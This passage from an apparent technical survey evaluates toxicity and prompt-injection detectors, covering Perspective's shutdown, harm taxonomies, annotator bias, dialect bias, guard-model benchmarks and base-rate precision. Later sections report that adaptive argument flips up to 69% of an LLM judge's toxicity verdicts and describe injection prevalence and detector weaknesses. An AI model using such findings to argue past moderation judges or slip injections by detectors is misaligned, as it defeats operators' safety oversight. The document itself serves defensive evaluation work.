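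Even the intended reading is unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so they don't correspond to the share of people who would agree or to how common toxicity is in real traffic. In Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, only 7.1% of 10,166 prompts to a public chatbot were toxic. Suppose that 70% of texts scoring 0.7 really are toxic in the balanced dataset. If toxic texts make up 7.1% of traffic instead, the odds that such a text is toxic become

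$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.071}{0.929} \approx 0.18$$

This is a probability of about 15%, so an operator who read the score as a 70% chance would be badly wrong. Many researchers were also badly wrong to count every text above 0.7 as toxic.

### A standard measure closes

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and came from Google. It also became part of two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, so researchers who wanted comparable results had to use it.

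Some developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from a model's training data and to test the finished model, which can hide Perspective's errors. For example, Perspective flags African American English too often, so filtering with it removes some harmless examples of the dialect. When the same tool is used for testing, the model then scores better for avoiding the dialect, and the test can't show what the filter removed.

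Jigsaw also retrained Perspective and gave researchers no way to keep using an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, though the models' answers were the same. A newer model could therefore have seemed less toxic than an older one only because researchers scored it later.

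Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of its Perspective service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody can use Perspective to score a new model or check an old result. Companies that use it to moderate traffic will have to choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 can mean something different on another detector.

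Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and have asked Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines. Researchers can run a replacement for Perspective on the same texts and see where its scores differ, but the archive has no scores for text written by new models. Retraining had already made many of Perspective's old and new scores hard to compare, so the closure does less damage to comparability than it might seem.

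The replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets, so it keeps much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the model's name.

### From one score to a list of harms

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a guard model from Meta and explains that tools for moderating comments suit assistants poorly because they apply a fixed policy and don't distinguish a user's requests from an assistant's answers. Llama Guard receives a list of categories along with the conversation, and an operator can edit the list. The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

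*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer list from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Its 12 categories also include defamation, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or finance.

Separate categories let an operator respond differently to different harms. The furniture shop could block hateful messages but pass messages about self-harm to a trained person. AILuminate treats sexual content as a hazard only in some settings, so the makers of a romance-writing tool could leave that category out of their checks, while the makers of a children's app could include it. An operator couldn't tell from a single toxicity score of 0.8 which kind of harm a text contained.

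The lists also cover harmful text that contains no rude words. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, and neither message is toxic in Jigsaw's sense. The table applies the three definitions to things an assistant might write.

| Text | Jigsaw | Llama Guard | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
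| "Only an idiot would order that sofa." | Toxic | Safe | Acceptable |
| A remark that demeans people for their religion | Toxic | Unsafe | Unacceptable |
| A polite suggestion to steal a tiger | Not toxic | Unsafe | Unacceptable |
| Advice to put all one's savings into one share, with no disclaimer | Not toxic | Safe | Unacceptable |

"Toxic" and "unsafe" therefore overlap, but neither fully includes the other, though researchers have often treated them as the same. Lin and colleagues gave jailbreak prompts their own label but also counted them as toxic, even when much of the wording seemed harmless. Inan and colleagues tested Perspective on prompts about weapons, a category it doesn't have. It scored 0.05, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 on violence and hate. They acknowledged the mismatch, but a reader who saw only an average would think Perspective was just bad at detecting toxicity.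 *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combined 106 categories, including emotions, hateful language and jailbreaks, and compared moderation tools mainly on whether they classified content as safe or unsafe.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model complied with more harmful requests after further training, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. An operator who monitored only toxicity could easily have missed the problem.

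Two lists can also use the same category name for different things. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ranked 13 open models on five benchmarks whose categories all came from AI companies' usage policies. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation was only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. Within a single benchmark, the ranking for hate matched the rankings for other harms much better, at 0.72, so a model's position depended more on the benchmark than on how it handled hate.

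One of the five, HarmEval, used Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 to select its prompts. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity therefore still affects a benchmark meant to measure something broader, and will continue to after Perspective closes.

### Whose judgement counts

Unlike a disagreement about whether a number has 16 digits, a disagreement about whether a joke is hateful doesn't have to mean that someone misread it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) collected ratings from 641 people on 15 posts and from another 173 people on 600 posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic.

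Judgments of toxicity also vary with people's backgrounds and experiences. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Adjusting Perspective to individual users improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Norms also vary by place, even within one language. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) cites research that found differences between North America, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

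Most datasets reduce these differences to one label by majority vote. Suppose a post insults a group that makes up 10% of the population. Of the people in that group, 90% consider it toxic, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall share is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 27\%$$

If four randomly chosen people label the post and three must agree, it gets the label "toxic" only about 6% of the time. A detector trained on such labels learns to classify the post as harmless, and a test that uses the same labels counts this as correct.

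Lin and colleagues used this three-out-of-four rule for *ToxicChat*. The four raters, all researchers on the project, agreed on 96% of a trial set, and the team later discussed conflicting labels until everyone agreed. This makes the labels consistent, but four colleagues at one university may still judge toxicity differently from many of the people who use an assistant.

*Annotators with Attitudes* also found that more conservative raters tended to give African American English higher toxicity ratings. Counting a text as toxic whenever some group objects would give these raters' objections more weight and silence people for their dialect. Publishing each rater's vote, as Jigsaw did for one dataset, lets an operator see who disagreed, but the operator still has to decide whose objections should count.

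Finding enough raters from every group is expensive, so Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested whether language models could estimate a group's opinion. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, then compared the answers with the judgements of at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

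That is a fairly low bar. If 60% of women consider a comment toxic, the average of $k$ yes-or-no labels typically differs from the true share by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{k}}$$

This comes to 28 percentage points for three women and 22 for five. But many datasets use no more raters than this, so a model's estimate could still be an improvement. The models also did better than individual people asked to guess a group's opinion. People tended to underestimate how many would object, and women made especially large errors when guessing men's opinions.

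The models were less reliable for smaller groups. On a second dataset, one model's errors grew as the groups became more specific, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at estimating how men's and non-binary people's opinions of a comment differed. The method is therefore weakest for some of the groups whose opinions are already lost in majority labels. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, because the model applied its own standard for toxicity instead of predicting how people would vote.

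Accurately estimating a group's opinion also doesn't give the group a say in the decision. Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions need the people affected to take part, even if a model could predict their answers. Deciding which slurs an assistant may repeat seems a good candidate.

### Toxic text in an assistant's traffic

Jigsaw's definition assumes a discussion among several people who might leave. A conversation with an assistant often involves only one person, and it matters more who wrote the text and what the user wants done with it.

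A user's abuse may be aimed only at the software. A customer whose sofa is three weeks late might call the furniture shop's assistant a useless piece of junk. The comment is rude, but blocking it would only make the customer angrier without resolving the complaint. If the assistant passes the conversation to an employee, the same words reach a person. A threat against the courier is serious whether software or a person reads it first. Lin and colleagues note that chatbot users mostly ask questions or give instructions, so a message can also be polite but ask for a toxic answer, such as a hateful joke.

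Abuse by the model is harder to excuse, because the company is responsible for what its assistant writes. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, grades toxic language by severity, from repeating a client's negative language without correcting it to introducing toxic language when the client's life may be at risk. Repeating "I'm a pathetic failure" and calling the client a failure might involve the same insult, but the second is much worse. Models can also be inconsistent between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, one model refused a harmful request in one run and made racist remarks about international students in another.

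Much of the toxic text in an assistant's traffic is quoted from someone else. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes between using words and mentioning them, for example to object to them. A customer who writes that the shop's driver called her a racist slur is mentioning the slur, and a filter that blocks her message stops her from reporting the abuse.

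How toxic language should be handled also depends on the task. A summary of that complaint can tell an employee what happened by saying "the driver used a racist slur", but a translation of a threatening letter needs to include the threat in full, because a softened version could hide a danger. A rule that removes toxic words from every reply would work for the summary but make the translation inaccurate.

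Fiction needs its own exception. Under AILuminate's guidelines, a character in a story may say things the assistant should not say in its own voice. Hateful views may also appear in educational text that treats the victims with respect. But calling something fiction doesn't always make it acceptable, because a user could ask for a "story" that consists entirely of abuse aimed at a real colleague.

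Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to judge the assistant's response but to use the prompt as context. A villain's speech may look like abuse if the detector receives only the response, but the prompt shows that a novelist asked for it.

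## How is toxicity detected, and where does detection fail?

A toxicity detector can use the prompt as context only if it is designed to take the prompt as input. The oldest detectors compare a single text with a list of words. The newest take a written policy and the whole conversation as input, so when a novelist asks for a villain's speech, the detector receives that request along with the speech.

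### From word lists to written policies

A word list flags any text that contains a listed word and, like the pattern rules for prompt injection, ignores the rest of the sentence. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives the example of a filter that blocks "kill" and so prevents people from discussing how to kill cancer cells.

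Changing the length of a list of offensive words mostly trades missed toxicity for false alarms, or the reverse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, scanned English test sentences with HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than 50 languages. The full list missed 46% of hateful sentences without slurs and flagged 70% of harmless sentences that resembled hate speech. After they removed very common words such as "people", the shortened list missed 61% and flagged 53%.

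Encoder classifiers for toxicity work much like those for prompt injection but usually give several scores. The widely used toxic-bert was trained on the web comments that Jigsaw released. It turns a text into a vector $h$ and has separate weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each of six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack.

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}}$$

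The six scores don't have to add up to 1, so one message can score high as both a threat and an insult. An operator can also set a lower threshold for threats than for insults.

A guard model is a language model further trained to judge conversations. Its input contains a policy, the conversation and instructions on how to answer. One of NVIDIA's templates, for example, contains a list of 23 categories of unsafe content and an instruction to rate the user's message and the assistant's response separately. The model writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it calculates a raw score for each possible next token. Software can convert the scores of the two verdict tokens into a probability, using the same formula that an encoder classifier uses for "benign" and "malicious", and compare that probability with a threshold.

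*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that such probabilities are calibrated. Machlovi and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.12 for GGuard, a guard model they built on Google's Gemma 3. Dividing the raw scores by about 3, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate without changing their order, reduced the error to 0.055. Accuracy stayed at 79%.

The threshold still matters a great deal. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.95 reduced the share of safe prompts GGuard flagged from 31% to 8%, but increased the share of unsafe prompts it missed from 10% to 35%.

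Some guard models let operators supply their own policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a policy written for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It covers requests for harmful content and text that is itself harmful, but makes an exception for a "benign mention" in education, news or fiction. The furniture shop could write a policy that tolerates rudeness towards the assistant but flags threats against couriers. To get the same behaviour from an encoder classifier, it would need labelled examples and would have to retrain the model.

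An LLM judge works in much the same way but isn't specially trained for the task. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models a short instruction to classify content and tested them alongside the specialised version.

### Is recall the right measure?

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 14 open models on 79,331 texts. The table includes the models with the highest and lowest recall and precision. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall, precision and number of safe texts.

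| Model | Kind | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | Guard model | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | Guard model | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| PoliteGuard | Encoder classifier | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma | Guard model | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | Guard model | 25% | 81% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | Encoder classifier | 16% | 65% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. But a program that flagged every text would rank first, with a recall of 100%. Its precision would be 55%, because 55% of the texts in the benchmark are unsafe, and its F1 would be 0.71, higher than that of eight of the 14 models.

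Qwen Guard's first place also depends on the researchers' decision to count its third verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have fallen to 47% and its false-positive rate to 7%, and it would have come tenth. The ranking therefore partly reflects how readily each model flags text. Prioritizing recall makes sense if flagged texts only go to a reviewer who has time to read them. If a flag blocks a customer, the operator should choose an acceptable false-positive rate and compare the models' recall at that rate.

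The labels are another problem. About 85% of the texts, including all the safe ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, and Harsh and colleagues labelled each of these unsafe if any of its seven Perspective scores exceeded 0.5. The benchmark therefore largely measures agreement with Perspective. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe texts from 55% to 24% and Qwen Guard's precision from 69% to 34%, although Qwen Guard's verdicts hadn't changed.

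Meta's Llama Guard caught 81% of violent content but only 12% of profanity, which may be because its policy doesn't forbid swearing. Harsh and colleagues suspect that it relies on keywords, but this is less likely because a keyword matcher should be best at profanity. EthicalEye, an encoder classifier, had the opposite pattern, catching 92% of profanity and 19% of violent content.

Some of the differences are real, however. On texts that people had labelled as harmful, Qwen Guard caught 95% and GPT-OSS Safeguard 36%.

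Artificial Analysis published its comparison in June 2026. It partnered with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, but describes the analysis as independent. It used 7,232 prompts from three datasets and averaged the F1 scores across them. In one dataset, ToxicChat, about 7% of the chatbot prompts are toxic, so a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of only 0.13. Another, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, so it penalises models that flag prompts because of their vocabulary.

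Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard model is best for every use. It suggests favouring recall in medical tools and child safety, and reducing false alarms in consumer chat and creative writing. This advice is more useful than a single ranking, although the comparison covered only users' prompts, not assistants' responses.

A model can also do badly because its categories don't match the operator's needs. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models and moderation services on texts that broke or followed rules from eight fields. In finance, a version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% of violations and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none, presumably because money laundering doesn't fit Azure's categories.

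### From web comments to assistant prompts

Classifiers trained on web comments learned from people talking to each other rather than instructing an assistant. In 2023, Lin and colleagues used ToxicChat to measure the effect of this difference. Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%. Most of the prompts that either one flagged were toxic. HateBERT, an encoder classifier, caught 77%, but only 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

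Badly chosen thresholds could account for some of these misses. To isolate the effect of the training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same encoder on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's web comments | 57% | 19% | 0.28 |
| Six older datasets combined | 50% | 37% | 0.43 |
| ToxicChat | 76% | 69% | 0.72 |

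The ToxicChat version did best even though some of the other datasets were ten times larger. It also caught 84% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 5% for the Jigsaw version.

Machlovi and colleagues report in 2026 that GGuard reached a macro F1 of 0.86 on ToxicChat. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for toxic prompts and the F1 for harmless ones. The F1 for harmless prompts can't exceed 1, so the F1 for toxic prompts must be at least 0.72. It is probably not much higher, because most prompts are harmless and the F1 for those is usually close to 1. GGuard was also trained on 1,948 ToxicChat prompts, so its result is similar to that of the 2023 classifier with suitable training data. Before this extra training, Gemma 3 reached a macro F1 of 0.78, which implies an F1 of at least 0.56 on toxic prompts, twice the score of the Jigsaw version.

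### Hate without slurs

Hate speech can be polite, with no slur or swear word for a classifier to detect. Surana and colleagues give the example of a claim that most members of some group are poor because they don't value education.

ToxiGen is a set of 274,000 machine-written statements like this one about 13 minority groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), its creators generated both toxic and harmless statements with GPT-3 and used a toxicity classifier during generation to find wording that was hard to classify. Training on ToxiGen doesn't solve the problem for assistants. In Lin and colleagues' test, a classifier trained on it caught 61% of the toxic prompts, but only 20% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

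Surana and colleagues used ToxiGen to test a method that steers GPT-2, an old language model, away from toxic words. They classed 100% of outputs as safe on ordinary prompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen prompts. They counted an output as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5, even if it was a politely worded stereotype, so the true share of safe outputs could be much lower.

Sabadin and colleagues tested detectors on HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose sentences experts wrote or checked. They chose about 140 hateful sentences per language that contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. They also chose harmless sentences that look like hate speech, for example because they mention a minority group or quote abuse to condemn it. The table gives the results for English.

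| Detector | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 61% | 53% |
| Encoder classifier | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15% | 41% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 9% | 26% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 1% | 61% |

The word list caught implicit hate largely by flagging words like "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms. PolyGuard had nearly perfect recall, but it flagged more harmless sentences than the word list did.

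Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems, although they tested other organisations' models on public data. The tests also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is judging requests to an assistant.

### Dialect and identity

Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so some of the bias came from the annotators.

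*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar gap when it tested toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. The average identity-attack scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively. African American English had the higher false-positive rate at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold wouldn't remove the gap.

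This doesn't prove that dialect alone caused the difference. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and used another model to identify the dialects. The two groups may also have differed in subject or in how much swearing they contained. The median score for African American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets raised the average. A better test would compare sentences that differ only in dialect, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying".

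Ghimire does give such a comparison for religion. Toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim at 0.90. A moderator with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second. Group names often appear in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

The same mistake can silence the people a filter is meant to protect. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often exchange mock insults as a form of solidarity, and the service scored the insults without considering the relationship between the speakers.

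Guard models can have the same bias. GGuard's false-positive rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for texts about Black or Muslim people than for texts about nonbinary people. Its miss rates differed much less between groups. The size of the gap depends on the comparison group, but a gap this large means that giving the model a detailed policy hadn't removed the bias.

Part of the cause may be the language models that guard models are built on. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that toxicity and quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, so a model has few ordinary examples to learn from.

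### Negation, quotation and fiction

Perspective often gave similar scores to an insult and its negation, such as "you are an idiot" and "you are not an idiot", which share almost all their words. In *Not-in-Perspective* (February 2026), Alexiou and Mertoguno added "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's data. Perspective classified only 0.3% of the modified comments as non-toxic. The newest works in the paper's bibliography date from 2022, so the test may have used an older version of Perspective.

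One remedy divides a sentence into segments and scores each one with Perspective. If a segment contains a negation and scores above 0.5, the method replaces its score $s$ with $1 - s$. It then averages the segment scores, giving longer segments more weight. In one example, this reduced the score from 0.80 to about 0.1. The best versions of the method classified 82% to 87% of the altered comments as non-toxic.

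The test measured only false alarms, because the researchers treated every altered comment as harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. The method could also miss real insults. In "You're not just an idiot, you're a dangerous one", "not" doesn't cancel the insult, but a program that reversed the score of the first half would treat it as a compliment. A model that interprets the whole sentence should be more reliable than a rule about one word. HateCheck includes negated hate among its harmless sentences, but the combined rates in the table don't show how well guard models handle it.

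Quoted hateful language is a clearer weakness. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 64% to 66% of counter-speech, in which someone quotes or refers to hateful language to oppose it. The furniture shop's customer did this when she reported the driver's slur.

A guard model's policy can allow quotation and fiction, as Artificial Analysis's policy does. The model still has to apply the exception correctly, and HateCheck doesn't test this for fiction. An operator who runs a writing tool should therefore test the detector on both villains' speeches and real abuse presented as a story.

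### What guard models correct

Guard models correct some of the encoder classifiers' errors. The best evidence is AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks implicit hate above harmless look-alikes, regardless of threshold. In Sabadin and colleagues' English test, the encoder classifier had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The two Qwen3Guard models reached 0.73 and 0.84, and PolyGuard reached 0.87. PolyGuard's many false alarms therefore come partly from its threshold, and an operator could reduce them by raising it.

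All of these models did worse than individual annotators, whose balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) was 0.99. The English test kept only sentences on which most annotators had agreed, so ordinary messages would be harder for people too.

Evidence is mixed on whether conversational context helps detection. Kang and colleagues found guard models more reliable on conversations than on single requests, but the conversations in their dataset gradually reveal what the user wants, so they may just contain more clues. In Lin and colleagues' 2023 experiment, giving a classifier the chatbot's reply as well as the user's prompt raised its F1 only from 0.721 to 0.726, not a significant difference.

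Sometimes the context that matters isn't in the conversation. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is alarming if an unknown adult sent it and harmless if an older brother is planning a surprise present. As with "Refund this order in full", no detector can distinguish the two cases from the words alone. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset that tests detectors on such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

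### Languages other than English

Guard models don't improve detection in every language. The table shows three guard models' AUC for ranking implicit hate above similar but harmless text, with the annotators' balanced accuracy for comparison.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
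| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models were much better than the small one in nine of the 11 languages tested. They were barely better in Arabic and Hindi, although PolyGuard's training covered both languages and Qwen3Guard's developers report support for 119 languages. The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as people often type them in chats, which may partly explain the difficulty. PolyGuard missed 40% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 1% in English.

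A gap between a detector's best and worst languages can arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that a detector with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tested on 100 sentences per language, would still show an average gap of 9 percentage points. PolyGuard's gap of 39 points is far too large to explain this way.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate in a language and still miss toxic text. The word list flagged only 4% of the harmless Arabic sentences and none of the harmless Hindi ones, but it missed all the implicit hate in both languages. A company with customers in several countries should ask for the false-positive and false-negative rates in each language.

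### Verdicts that change

An LLM judge may give a different verdict on the same text if someone repeats the question or argues with the answer. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, August 2026) measured this in nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included judging ToxiGen statements and the safety of conversations.

The researchers repeated a request, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments, none of which gave the judges new information. On average, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. This result is the most relevant to an ordinary detector, which gives one verdict and receives no objections.

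Challenging the judge's verdicts had a much larger effect. The researchers asked a language model for a yes-or-no verdict on ToxiGen statements, then challenged that verdict for up to ten turns. Expressing mild doubt changed 19% of verdicts, and falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 25%. When another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, the figure rose to 69%. ToxiGen was one of the more stable tasks. On the least stable, recognising AI-written text, adaptive arguments changed up to 91% of verdicts.

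When the correct answer was known, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive pressure were for the worse, so pushing back was a poor way to correct errors. The arguments themselves may not have favoured wrong answers. If a judge is right about 60% of difficult texts and changes its verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be mistakes.

These rates are probably higher than on ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected borderline texts. On an unfiltered sample for one safety task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though adaptive pressure was just as effective. The results matter most for companies that let users appeal to the same judge, since a persistent user could get an abusive message approved by arguing with it.

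Yes-or-no verdicts more often changed to the stricter answer, such as "toxic", while ratings from 1 to 5 more often moved towards the lenient end.

Disagreement among the nine models before any pressure was applied best predicted which verdicts would change. It worked better than asking one model the same question repeatedly. A company that handles appeals could therefore give the text to several models, without the user's arguments, and send it to a person if the models disagree.

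## What happens when all three detectors run on live traffic?

A company can have people review doubtful verdicts only if there are few enough for them to check. Live traffic may produce thousands a day, because almost every message is harmless and the detectors wrongly flag a fraction of the harmless ones.

### One attack in ten thousand messages

Suppose an assistant handles one million messages a day, 100 of them are prompt injections, and its injection detector has a recall of 90%. The table shows an average day at three false-positive rates.

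| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, staff would get about 111 false alarms for every real attack. If they spent 30 seconds on each alarm, one day's alarms would take 84 hours to review.

If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are attacks, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

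$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When attacks are this rare, better recall hardly improves precision. In the first row, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would increase precision to 8.3%.

On the open web, injections may be rarer still. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found them on about 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 100,000. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 12 million harmless pages in that collection. Some of the injections were only website owners' attempts to protect their content from AI systems, so hostile pages are even less common. A company under deliberate attack would encounter far more injections.

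The effect is just as large for detectors that do very well in ordinary tests. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.988, but they calculated that its precision would fall from 89% with nine harmless messages for every attack to 7% with 999.

Precision also depends on what the harmless traffic is like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. The precision would have been 11.7% if all the harmless cases had been ordinary and 3.9% if they had all been difficult. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the harmless examples.

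Operators can check flagged messages with a second detector. If it also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it will flag 81 of the attacks and about 100 of the false alarms. That raises the precision from 0.9% to 45%, though 19 attacks now get through instead of 10. But detectors with similar training data tend to make similar mistakes. If the second one flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the precision would be only 1.6%.

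### Testing at very low false-positive rates

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test injection detectors at false-positive rates operators can accept. Classifiers normally pick whichever label is more likely, which treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. *PromptShield* instead chooses a target false-positive rate between 1% and 0.05%, finds the threshold that produces it, and measures recall at that threshold.

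They consider the lowest rates especially important for companies that provide models, whose detectors would scan ordinary chats as well as data from applications. Ordinary chats contain almost no injections because users have little reason to attack themselves.

The table gives recall on their benchmark. PromptShield is also the name of their own detector, which they trained in several versions.

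| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 95% | 65% | 48% |
| PromptShield, built on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43% | 31% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The DeBERTa version missed more than half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, despite an AUC of 0.976. Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than PIGuard but caught fewer attacks at that rate. Its recall was 13% here, compared with the 71% Meta had reported at the same rate on its own test data.

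These results also show that recall drops as the false-positive rate falls, whereas the earlier example kept it at 90%. On the same million messages, the best PromptShield version would catch 95 attacks with 9,999 false alarms or, at a stricter setting, 65 attacks with 1,000 false alarms. Precision at the stricter setting would be about 6%, not the 8% in the earlier example.

Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data itself, so their results are probably a little too favourable. Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless texts would produce about five false alarms, and one more or fewer would change the estimate by a fifth. Operators can get a larger sample from their own traffic by counting every flag as a false alarm. If only one message in 10,000 is an attack, this adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the estimated rate.

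### Three detectors and fifty tool results

Now suppose the assistant has separate detectors for injections, personal data and toxicity, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless messages that at least one of them flags is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%$$

That is about 29,700 messages out of a million. If the three detectors always made their mistakes on the same messages, the share would be 1%. Even if their mistakes never overlapped, it couldn't exceed 3%, so independent errors are close to the worst case.

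Agents have a bigger problem, because one task can involve many checks. If an agent reads 50 harmless tool outputs, again with independent errors at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

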